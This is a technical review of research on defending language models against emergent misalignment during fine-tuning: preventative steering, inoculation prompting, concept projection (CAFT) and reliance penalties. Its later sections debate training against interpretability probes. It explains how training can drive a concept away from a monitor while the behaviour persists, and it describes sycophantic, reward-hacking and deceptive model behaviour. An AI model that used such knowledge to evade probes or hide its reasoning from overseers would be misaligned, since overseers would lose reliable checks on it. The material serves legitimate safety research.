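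MMLU measures what the model knew before fine-tuning, so it can miss a loss in what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, such as the 14-point drop in accuracy on new facts. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this kind of loss by training the Qwen model on evil answers converted to capital letters. A selective defence would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. They compared steering with inoculation prompting, in which a developer instructs the model in the training examples to show the unwanted trait, then drops the instruction after training. Inoculation prompting was weaker when they used several such instructions and picked one at random for each example.

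| Defence during training | Evil score afterwards | Letters written in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 99% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61 | 97% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 33 | 58% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18 | 12% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Inoculation, ten prompts | 81 | 97% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 33 | 50% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 2 | 2% |

With both methods, every setting that brought the evil score below 20 also stopped the model from learning most of the capitals. The strengths in this table aren't directly comparable with those in the experiment on new facts, because Grant and colleagues steered at one layer and Chen, Arditi and colleagues steered at all of them.

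*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025), an independent comparison, reports a similar trade-off. When models learned from fixed examples, steering with an evil vector prevented emergent misalignment and kept answers coherent, but it made the models worse at the narrow task in those examples. In reinforcement learning, it could stop a model from learning the task at all, probably because the model trains on its own outputs, which the vector has already distorted. The best overall results in the comparison came from mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them badly. Unlike preventative steering, this simple method needs no access to activations during fine-tuning.

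### Inoculation prompting

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. separately introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. A typical instruction is "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The method requires no vector or choice of layer. It has also worked in at least one reinforcement-learning setting at a large developer, where MacDiarmid et al. (2025) reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks.

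The method depends on finding an instruction that makes the model show the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three cases where prompts failed to do this: a model that refused to write hate speech, a cipher that the model couldn't yet use, and a base model, which followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while preventative steering did well in two of the three. However, no answer pair passed the original selection rule, so the researchers had to relax it to get a vector.

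Inoculation prompting can also leave behind a trait that ordinary tests miss. In the same study, models that seemed safe without a system prompt showed the unwanted trait again when a prompt forbade it or merely shared some words with the training instruction. An instruction such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" can therefore bring back the behaviour it prohibits. Riché and colleagues attribute this to conditionalization, meaning the model has learned to show the trait when certain features of the training prompt are present.

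Steering adds no words to the prompt, but its results can still depend on the system prompt used for testing. Grant and colleagues trained their models with one system prompt, then tested them with that prompt and with another. The model steered at strength 2 had an evil score of 33 with the training prompt and 5 with the other. The model inoculated with three prompts scored 32 and 1, respectively. The undefended model's score was only about 7 points lower with the second prompt. A developer who tested the defended models only with the second prompt would have wrongly concluded that the defence was almost complete.

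For these defences to work, the added vector or instruction has to be related to the trait, or at least to a neighbouring one. When Grant and colleagues tried a random vector, the models still acquired 98% of the undefended evil score, and with neutral instructions they acquired 95%. If the defences worked only because the model learned to associate being evil with the presence of something unusual, these additions should have protected it too. Instructions to be sycophantic gave some protection against evil, though the amount varied widely with the wording.

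### Why the vaccine account is incomplete

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. Adding an evil vector during training removes the pressure on the model to become evil itself to fit the data. This corresponds to $\alpha = 3$ in the one-number example. If this were the full explanation, adding the vector should make the training answers easier to predict, and adding more of it than is needed to fit the data should bring no further benefit.

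Neither prediction held in Grant and colleagues' main experiment. Before training, the model's average loss on the evil answers was 3.70 per token. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, as the vaccine account predicts. The evil vector at strength 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did. The evil vector lowered the loss only at strengths up to 1, with the largest drop at 0.75. Yet protection kept improving at higher strengths, with the evil score after training falling from 63 at strength 1 to 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9. The vaccine account therefore fits inoculation prompting better than it fits adding the evil vector, the method Anthropic proposed it to explain.

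Grant and colleagues also measured whether training pushed the activations towards or away from evil. At the steered layer, they took the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation, so a positive value means a push towards evil. The cosine was 0.012 without a defence, −0.021 with steering at strength 2, and close to zero, at 0.002, with inoculation prompts. In the one-number example, steering is therefore like $\alpha = 5$ and prompting is like $\alpha = 3$.

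The gradient along the vector is the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength, so training reverses its push along the vector at the strength where the loss is lowest. In the table above, the starting loss falls from 4.5 to 0, then rises to 2 as the push reverses. In the Qwen model, the cosine changed sign between strengths 0.5 and 0.75, next to the minimum of the loss.

The reversal helps explain why steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues first made a model evil, with a score of 92, and then trained it on more evil data. With steering at strength 2, its final score was 61 points lower than without a defence. With three inoculation prompts, the difference was less than one point. Single prompts reduced the score of a mildly evil model from 34 to about 26, while steering reduced it to 2.

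One experiment altered the gradient, but not the activations, to test whether the gradient's direction matters in itself. At every layer, it forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from evil. After one pass through the evil data, the evil score was 0.5, compared with 90 without the change. Forcing the component towards evil made a model evil even when it trained on harmless data. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

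However, deleting the component left the evil score at 90. In the one-number example, deletion would have kept $h$ at 0, so the model must have acquired the trait through other directions. Deleting the component during steering raised the evil score from 24 to 43, which removed some of the protection but left much of it. Deleting it during inoculation made no difference. The reversed push is therefore one of several causes of steering's effect, and inoculation prompting doesn't depend on it.

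The cosine is still a useful check because a developer can compute it before training. On the Qwen model, it correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. But it can also mislead, as with the hallucination vector, which reversed the push strongly but reduced the hallucination score only from 99 to 86 when used for steering. Steering had kept hallucination at its original level in the experiment on new facts, so success with one dataset doesn't guarantee success with another that induces the same trait more strongly.

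### Projecting concepts out

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues designed CAFT for cases where a developer cannot observe the unwanted behaviour in advance. A model might behave well whenever someone tests it, for example, which leaves no bad answers to train against. CAFT needs no examples of the unwanted behaviour and no data from the situations in which it would appear. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, and look for candidate directions in its activations.
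2. Read the texts on which each candidate is most active, and choose the candidates that represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data with the chosen directions projected out.

The candidate directions came from two methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations changed most between the original and the fine-tuned model. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. After fine-tuning on insecure code, some of these directions were active on texts about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

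For several directions at once, the projection is

$$h' = (I - VV^\top)h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the columns of $V$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Take a single direction $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation $h$ = (2, 1). The component of $h$ along $v$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting $2v$ = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $v$.

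The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same matrix. If the gradient from the later layers is (1, 3), its component along $v$ is 3, and removing that component leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Later layers cannot use the concept from this activation, and earlier layers get no gradient through it that would strengthen or weaken the concept. CAFT makes the model learn the new task without the concept, but leaves the concept in the model. When the developer removes the projection after fine-tuning, the later layers receive (2, 1) again.

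CAFT also doesn't fully block a concept, because it projects at only a few layers and a layer in between can add the concept back. Casademunt and colleagues warn that a model may learn to get around the projection, or may generalize badly through a different concept that nobody thought to remove.

### CAFT's three tasks

In the first task, models learned to write insecure code. CAFT with principal components made misaligned answers about six times rarer in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the team's published figures range from ten to eighteen times. Sparse autoencoders helped less. Both models could still write insecure code. Slower learning alone does not explain the effect, because models trained on fewer examples wrote code as insecure as the CAFT models' but were much more misaligned. Projecting out random components or the largest ones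 worked less well than projecting out the ones researchers had chosen.

Riché and colleagues point out that a method that blocks all generalization would look excellent in tests of this kind, because the wanted result is a narrow skill and the unwanted result is its spread to other topics. In practice, though, developers usually want the useful part of the training to generalize.

CAFT's other two tasks partly answer this objection, because they required models to generalize correctly to new questions. In the gender-bias task, a model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in every training example that pronoun also matched a stereotype about someone's profession. In the double-question task, each item contained two questions, for instance one about sports and one about grammar, and the model had to learn which to ignore. The wrong cue also gave the right answer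 throughout training in this task. For the test, Casademunt and colleagues reversed the relationship between the two cues in each task. Ordinary fine-tuning usually led to wrong answers, and CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks.

CAFT didn't always succeed. When one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns, the researchers struggled to find directions that separated these related kinds of grammar. Choosing directions also took a lot of manual work, and automated choices worked less well than human ones. CAFT's selectivity is therefore limited by the directions people can find and interpret.

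Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine settings where the training data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAFT because in four settings they reported the best of three versions of steering and prompting, and because they found CAFT's directions using a different procedure, with a language model as judge. The uncertainty across settings was also large. Their results give reason to doubt that CAFT is the best general choice, but they don't show that it fails when researchers choose the directions carefully.

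The projection can also remove the skill the developer wants. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied a similar projection while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice. To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The projection cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

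But the model also stopped giving bad advice on the topic it had trained on, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0.00. Nadaf notes that both results come from the same alignment ratings, so a general improvement in the ratings would produce both. The contrast with CAFT's coding task still makes sense, because a model can write insecure code without playing a reckless character, but giving reckless advice may be part of that character. If it is, no projection could remove the character and leave the advice.

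### When projection acts as steering

CAFT sets the component along an unwanted direction to zero, but the component may not be zero when the concept is absent. If a model's activation along the evil vector is usually −2 and rises to 1 when the model is being evil, setting it to zero adds 2 in the usual case. This moves the model towards evil during training, as preventative steering does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggested that this was why CAFT worked against evil and sycophancy in their tests.

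The shift could be large. Grant and colleagues found that, on evil texts, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average component of −22.9 along the evil vector. Setting this component to zero would therefore move the activation 22.9 units towards evil, about four times as far as undefended training on those texts moved it. They measured one vector in one model, so the result doesn't establish what happened in CAFT's own experiments.

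Casademunt and colleagues later tested the two parts of their method separately. In one version, they subtracted the component from the activation but let the gradient through, treating the subtracted part as a constant. In the other, they changed only the gradient. For one of their two models, the first version worked nearly as well as full CAFT, so most of the benefit could have come from an effect like steering. For the other model, the first version had no effect and the gradient-only version recovered most of the benefit. They don't know why the models differed.

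The second result seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the gradient along the evil vector made no difference. Nadaf also found no benefit from projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradient; 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. But that experiment trained a different set of weights from the one that projected the directions out of the activations, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of where the projection is applied.

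Differences in how the directions were chosen may explain the conflict. Casademunt and colleagues took theirs from the changes that fine-tuning had made, so blocking the gradient there prevented changes that training was known to make. Nadaf, like Grant and colleagues, found directions by prompting the original model, and fine-tuning could have produced the same behaviour through other directions. Casademunt and colleagues say that the gradient effect requires knowing in advance which directions fine-tuning will change. Preventative steering should need less precision, since any vector that produces the behaviour can supply it during training. Nobody has compared the two sources of directions on the same model and data, which would directly test this explanation.

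### What an overseer gains

Both methods use a known direction to control what a model learns, but they do not place a concept where an overseer can find it. Fine-tuning with either one makes the model less likely to acquire the trait and leaves the overseer with the same direction as before. How well that direction still works as a monitor is a separate question.

Persona vectors can be used directly for oversight. Anthropic reports that the evil vector tends to become active before the model gives an evil answer, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the user sees anything. Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to screen training data, by estimating how far each example would move a model towards a trait. They trained models on the examples with the highest and lowest estimates for each trait in a collection of real conversations. Models trained on the high-scoring examples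 showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones. The screening also caught examples that a language-model judge had passed, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which were linked to sycophancy.

The vector's readings need careful interpretation after preventative steering. Grant and colleagues ran their trained models on the same evil texts, without any vector or inoculation prompt, and measured the average component along the original evil vector.

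| Training on evil data | Evil score of the model's answers | Change in the component along the evil vector |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32 | +2.2 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 33 | −7.0 |

The two defended models behaved about equally badly, but the vector's readings moved in opposite directions. The steered model scored lower on the vector than the original model, even though the original gave almost no evil answers. An overseer who kept the original model's alarm threshold would miss more evil texts after steering. The vector might still separate evil texts from harmless ones if the readings for both fell by the same amount, but these measurements cover only evil texts, so they can't show whether that happened.

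The low reading is expected, because steering with $\alpha = 5$ in the one-number example lowers the same number that the vector measures. After a developer has used a vector in training, a low reading on it is therefore not independent evidence that the trait is gone. Inoculation prompting doesn't use the vector in training, so the vector is a fairer test afterwards.

Other evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, but it concerns steering a model rather than reading its representations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model raised its score on an honesty test from 46% to between 75% and 79% and roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers. The paper concludes that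 fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. The result doesn't establish this, because a vector can steer a model even if it only partly overlaps with the direction the model now uses.

Drake and Eberstadt found an example of such partial overlap. They built a persona vector using Chen, Arditi and colleagues' procedure and compared it with a direction taken from a fine-tuned model's own misaligned answers. The two overlapped only modestly, yet adding either one to the original base model made it misaligned. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, projecting out a direction taken from that model's own answers cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while projecting out the separately built vector left them at 27%. The best result came at the last layer, where the projection acts directly on the output, so this is weak evidence against the vector. Still, a vector that produces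 a trait when added will not necessarily suppress it when removed.

None of these experiments fitted a probe before preventative steering or CAFT and then measured its AUROC afterwards. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to map the traits of two open models, also does not establish whether the map remains accurate after fine-tuning.

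## Training a model not to rely on a concept it still represents

Reliance shaping adds a term to the training loss that penalizes a model's later layers for using a concept, which neither CAFT nor preventative steering does. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting neural networks, describe the method in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

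One example is a model that scores résumés. It may represent an applicant's gender, but it should give the same score to two résumés that differ only in gender. Gender would then be expressed in the activations, but the model would not rely on it, meaning it would not influence the score. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb needs something like the reverse, because it must rely on recognizing harm while keeping harmful content out of its answer.

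An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions gender, but can't tell from the score whether gender affected it. Ordinary training may not stop the model from using gender. If every successful applicant in the training data is a man with long experience, a model that uses gender can reach the same loss as one that uses experience. The penalty pushes training toward the model that uses experience.

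### Measuring influence on the output

The method splits the model at a chosen layer. Everything up to that layer is the encoder, which turns an input into an activation $z$. Everything after it is the readout, which turns $z$ into a number $s(z)$, such as the résumé's score. If $v$ is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $\nu(z, v)$ is some measure of the concept's influence on the output, the loss is

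$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \nu(z, v)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At any finite strength, the model may keep some reliance on the concept if this lowers the task loss enough.

Suppose the readout is $s = 2z_1 + z_2$, the concept lies along $z_1$, and the activation is (0.5, 1), so the output is 2. The table shows five ways to measure the concept's influence.

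| Measure | Calculation | Influence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output along the concept | weight on $z_1$ | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting the concept coordinate | output falls from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping in another example's value, here −1 | output falls from 2 to −1 | −3 | 9 |
| Adding random noise, here 0.1 | output rises from 2 to 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

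If training cuts the readout's weight on $z_1$ from 2 to 0, every penalty in the table falls to zero, and the model no longer uses the concept. But training could instead change the encoder so that $z_1$ goes from 0.5 to 0. Gradient times input would then be 2 × 0 = 0, while the gradient penalty would stay at 4. A model can therefore satisfy the gradient-times-input penalty by no longer encoding the concept, leaving a monitor nothing to read. It can satisfy the deletion penalty the same way, since deleting a coordinate that is already zero changes nothing. For gradient times input, a developer can prevent this by treating the value of $z_1$ as a constant in the backward pass, as the stopgrad function does in gradient routing.

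When the encoder is frozen and the readout is linear, the choice of measure hardly matters. Each penalty, averaged over examples, equals the squared weight on the concept times a positive constant, so it is zero only when the weight is zero. The constant is 1 for the gradient, the average of $z_1^2$ for gradient times input, and the variance of the noise for noise. Fel and colleagues prove that if some solution does the task as well as possible without the concept, a penalty of any strength selects such a solution.

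The measures can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when $z_1$ passes 0, and $z_1$ is either −1 or 1 in every training example. The output is flat around both values, so the gradient is zero at every example, even though the concept completely determines the output. Swapping $z_1$ values between examples would reveal this dependence.

The linear case also shows why projection and steering don't train the readout to ignore a concept. Suppose the encoder is frozen and the readout has an adjustable offset. Adding 3 to $z_1$ during training raises every output by 6, which the offset can cancel by falling by 6, so the weight on $z_1$ can stay at 2. Projecting out $z_1$ blocks the gradient to its weight, so that weight also stays at 2.

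Before the penalty was used on language models, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied it to image classifiers in *From Hope to Safety*, adding the squared gradient along a concept direction to the loss. One classifier had learned that people with a visible collar are rarely blond, because the training photographs included many dark-haired men in suits. The researchers froze every layer up to the penalized one so that the concept direction would not change. They could also apply the penalty to a single class, which left the concept available for recognizing other classes. Fel and colleagues extend the method to other measures of influence and to encoders that are still being trained.

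### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on a model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures. In all 2,066 training pictures, the waterbirds appeared over water and the landbirds over land, so the model could label every picture correctly from the background alone. In the test, each of 256 new birds appeared on both backgrounds. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. A model that used only the background would score 0%.

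To find the background's direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background and averaged the change in activation from land to water. This required no bird labels. They recomputed the direction every 100 steps while the encoder was training.

DINOv2, an image model, had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% after ordinary training. A penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure of influence. A penalty at the ninth block of layers raised it somewhat less, to between 85.9% (gradient times input) and 93.8% (swapping). These gains did not make the model worse at its intended task, since that task is recognizing the bird.

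When the encoder was frozen, projecting the background out of the activations worked about as well as the penalties, so accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer reliance shaping. Reliance shaping may still have an advantage because it can leave the background readable, though whether it did depended on the penalty and the layer.

The same penalties can make a model use one part of a picture and ignore another. Fel and colleagues trained one readout to rely on the saw in pictures of chainsaws and another to rely on the wood. Covering the wood lowered the second readout's score for "chainsaw" by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. Covering the saw lowered the first readout's score by about 63%. Training can also teach a conditional rule, as with a readout for golf balls that relied mainly on the tee when one was visible and on the ball otherwise. Covering part of a picture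 tests the model's behaviour without using the measure the penalty is based on, so the results are good evidence that the training changed what these readouts use.

### Why a good detector can be the wrong direction

A linear probe is trained to find the direction that best separates examples with a concept from examples without it. This can be quite different from the direction a penalty requires, which is the one along which the activation moves when the concept changes.

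Suppose $z_1$ is 1 higher over water and 1 lower over land, but also rises with the brightness of the picture, while $z_2$ measures brightness alone:

$$z_1 = t + n, \qquad z_2 = n$$

Here $t$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and $n$ is the brightness. The best detector is $z_1 - z_2$, because the brightness cancels and leaves $t$. A probe would therefore point along (1, −1), but changing the background moves the activation only along (1, 0).

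The readout $s = z_1 + z_2$ has gradient (1, 1). The gradient's component along the probe's direction is proportional to 1 − 1 = 0, so a penalty along that direction would be zero even though the output is 2 higher over water than over land. A penalty along (1, 0) reaches zero only when the readout no longer depends on $z_1$. The difference of means points along (1, 0) as long as the two groups are equally bright on average.

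In the bird experiment with a frozen encoder, penalizing gradient times input along the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% along the direction of a probe fitted to the same images. Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions that put different weights on predicting the background and capturing variation in the activations. The direction chosen only for prediction did worst, at 61–63%. Accuracy was highest in a broad range around the difference of means and fell again as the direction turned towards the one along which the activations vary most.

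Dreyer and colleagues had found the same problem by adding an artefact, such as a timestamp, to images and measuring how the activations changed. Directions fitted by classifiers had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change, while a direction computed from the correlation between activations and labels had one above 0.9. When the labels are yes or no, this second direction points the same way as the difference of means. A developer would not notice the problem from detection scores, since probes and differences of means scored almost the same at detection in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

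The difference of means, however, needs balanced examples. If most of the pictures with water also show waterbirds, the difference between the averages includes both the bird and the background. Penalizing that direction would discourage the model from using the bird, which it should use. The paired pictures avoid this because each bird appears on both backgrounds, but nobody can add deception to a conversation or remove it as cleanly as they can change a background.

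### Letting an AI agent look for the shortcut

Fel and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for in the bird experiment, but in another experiment, on chest X-rays, they asked an AI agent to find it. The task was to recognize a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this by inserting a drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. They trained a model on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither.

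The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a frozen medical image model into 12,288 features, and kept the 120 that best separated the two halves of the training set. For each one, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which the feature was most active and asked how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. One version of the instructions mentioned drains. When the other version asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of the disease, Claude identified electrode leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains. They then used the selected features to sort X-rays by how strongly they showed these cues, and calculated directions from the differences between them.

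Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With directions from either set of instructions, several penalties matched or beat training on balanced data. Sets of eight directions worked better than a single direction, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the X-rays contained several shortcuts.

This is a modest success. The test had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and 56% is barely better than chance. The procedure also depended on someone knowing about the drains. The agent never saw a drain label, but the researchers used those labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they calculated the directions. They also chose the penalty's strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing which patients had drains. The agent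 can help name a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that a developer could correct one that nobody had suspected.

### Sycophancy learned from harmless-looking answers

The language-model experiments used a problem that arose in a real training process. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, and replied to its answers with 11 different challenges, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

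The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example pairs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and DPO trains the model to favour the chosen answer more strongly than before. Almost none of the examples show a user objecting to a fact, but in nearly half of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

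Training on just those pairs raised the rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the smaller model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The student therefore learned sycophancy from differences between the two models spread across many ordinary answers. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did little to prevent this.

Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and penalized the influence of a sycophancy direction on the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. They computed the direction before DPO, as the difference between the model's mean activations on replies that gave in and on replies that held firm. They wanted DPO to improve capability without changing the model's level of sycophancy.

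Penalizing gradient times input kept sycophancy near its earlier level, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was about the same as after ordinary DPO. Data filtering, changing the reward for individual answers and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. Preventative steering along the same direction did better than these methods but worse than the penalty.

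Gradient times input also worked on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because DPO had increased its sycophancy less and the uncertainty was larger relative to that increase.

The other measures of influence that Fel and colleagues describe, including swapping and noise, failed in this setting, so the equivalence proved for linear readouts is a poor guide to which penalty will work in a language model. Fel and colleagues conjecture that these measures need the behaviour to be visible in individual examples, whereas gradient times input and preventative steering greatly change the direction of the training updates.

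Another finding raises doubts about whether the penalty worked by changing what the later layers use. Fel and colleagues copied blocks of layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying single blocks from after the penalized layer did not reduce sycophancy. Copying the right five consecutive blocks, ending at or just after that layer, produced up to 76% of the full reduction, with almost no change in benchmark accuracy. So most of the useful change was in how the earlier layers computed the activation, which gradient times input can influence directly. A refitted probe could still read sycophancy, so the model hadn't simply stopped encoding it. But the result is less like the résumé example than the name "reliance shaping" suggests.

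The sycophancy test is also limited because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't distinguish a stubborn model from a useful one that keeps its correct answers but accepts correction when it is wrong. It also doesn't measure other kinds of sycophancy, such as flattery.

### Limits

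The penalty covers only the directions a developer gives it. A résumé screener trained to ignore gender could still use career gaps, which may be more common among women and may be represented along a different direction. Using eight directions in the X-ray experiment reduces this problem for drains, but the model could still rely on another direction that carries information about them.

Fel and colleagues built the bird and X-ray training sets so that the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. This makes the test hard, because methods that give more weight to rare counterexamples have none to use. But the test is also easy in that there was one main shortcut, and the researchers had balanced images for finding directions and checking the result. A developer with that many balanced examples could often train on them instead. The sycophancy experiment is better evidence for practical use,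 because the problem arose from ordinary training data and the fix did not change that data.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results. In February 2026, it set out a programme called "intentional design", which aims to use interpretability to guide training. It sells a product called Silico, which it advertises alongside research such as *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. This is no reason to reject the measurements, but comparisons between methods depend on how carefully researchers tune each one, so an independent test would be useful. The sycophancy experiment is a good candidate because Goodfire has published the code and Ai2 has published OLMo's preference data and intermediate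 checkpoints.

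## How training pressure moves a concept away from its monitor

Reliance penalties use a concept direction in training, and an overseer may want to use the same direction to monitor the trained model. Many safety researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools for both purposes, because training could make the monitor's readings useless.

### The most forbidden technique

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training a model with interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". If developers train only on a model's outputs, a tool that reads its activations remains an independent check. If they also train on the tool's readings, the readings can improve either because the model has stopped misbehaving or because its activations have changed in a way the tool doesn't detect, and developers can't tell which from the readings alone. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly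 contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

The two-number layer from the start of this report shows that a low probe score can have two causes. When the average poison request moved to (0, 4), the original probe scored it the same as the average harmless request, (1, 1), but later layers could still distinguish the two. A penalty on high scores would be just as low if the poison average moved to (1, 1) itself, and then later layers couldn't distinguish them either.

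Detectors have lost accuracy in other studies too, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that the representation had changed mainly at the monitored layer.

### Whether training can change what the tool reads

Byrnes accepts the objection for the straightforward version of this training in language models, but argues that much depends on whether training can directly change the representation that the tool reads. Fel and colleagues show that this depends on how a probe is used. If the probe's score is part of the loss and the gradient flows back through the probe, training can lower an answer's score without changing its text. If the score only reduces the reward for finished answers, as in reinforcement learning, training makes low-scoring answers more likely but has no gradient that directly lowers a given answer's score.

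The second way is safer at first. Suppose a model cheats in 500 of 1,000 answers, and a probe flags 99% of the cheating and none of the honest answers. Only five of the 505 unflagged answers involve cheating, so rewarding unflagged answers mostly rewards honesty. But if cheating earns a higher task reward, those five answers get the highest rewards, and training will make similar answers more common. In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes makes the same point about deception, arguing that reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm but will reinforce one that occurs by chance.

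Byrnes hopes for a system that stores its beliefs and desires in separate places, as the human brain arguably does. The tool would read the beliefs, and rewards based on its readings would train only the desires. Language models have no such division. A reader of the post suggested creating one with gradient routing, so that these rewards update only the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a model could have such parameters and still perform well.

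### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on model internals. Nanda's main reason is that some requirements are easier to state in terms of internals than behaviour, such as the requirement that a model act well for the right reasons and not because it has noticed a test. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. Nanda also doubts that forbidding training on internals protects much at present, since no existing lie detector is reliable enough to serve as the final check on a model.

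Nanda would replace a fixed rule with the empirical question of how much a method improves behaviour before it damages the detectors that would check it. Critics worry that a developer whose method removes bad behaviour on every available test will have little incentive to look for hidden damage, and may treat a lack of evidence of harm as permission to use the method. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily run the check. That is true for open models, but outsiders can't repeat a large company's training run.

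Nanda also makes two predictions. The first is that gradient descent usually takes the easiest way to lower the loss. If the only way to do well on a task is to get around an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by learning what the developer intended, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning the intended solution.

Nanda's second prediction is that refitting the probe during training, say every 100 steps, is more dangerous than keeping it fixed. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably still read the concept by fitting a new one, whereas training against a probe that is continually refitted penalizes every form of the concept that such a probe can read. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026)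 kept updating their probes and could still read the concepts linearly afterwards, but Fel and colleagues studied a small network that behaved as Nanda predicted.

### Goodfire's rule and its exception

Goodfire proposes choosing methods that don't work against the loss. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, where the developer wants the model to learn the maths but not the style. Goodfire concedes that projecting the pirate directions out of every gradient will eventually fail, because if the data require a concept, the model will find another way to express it. The loss stays high on pirate words until the model can predict them, and the model can use any direction that helps it do so.

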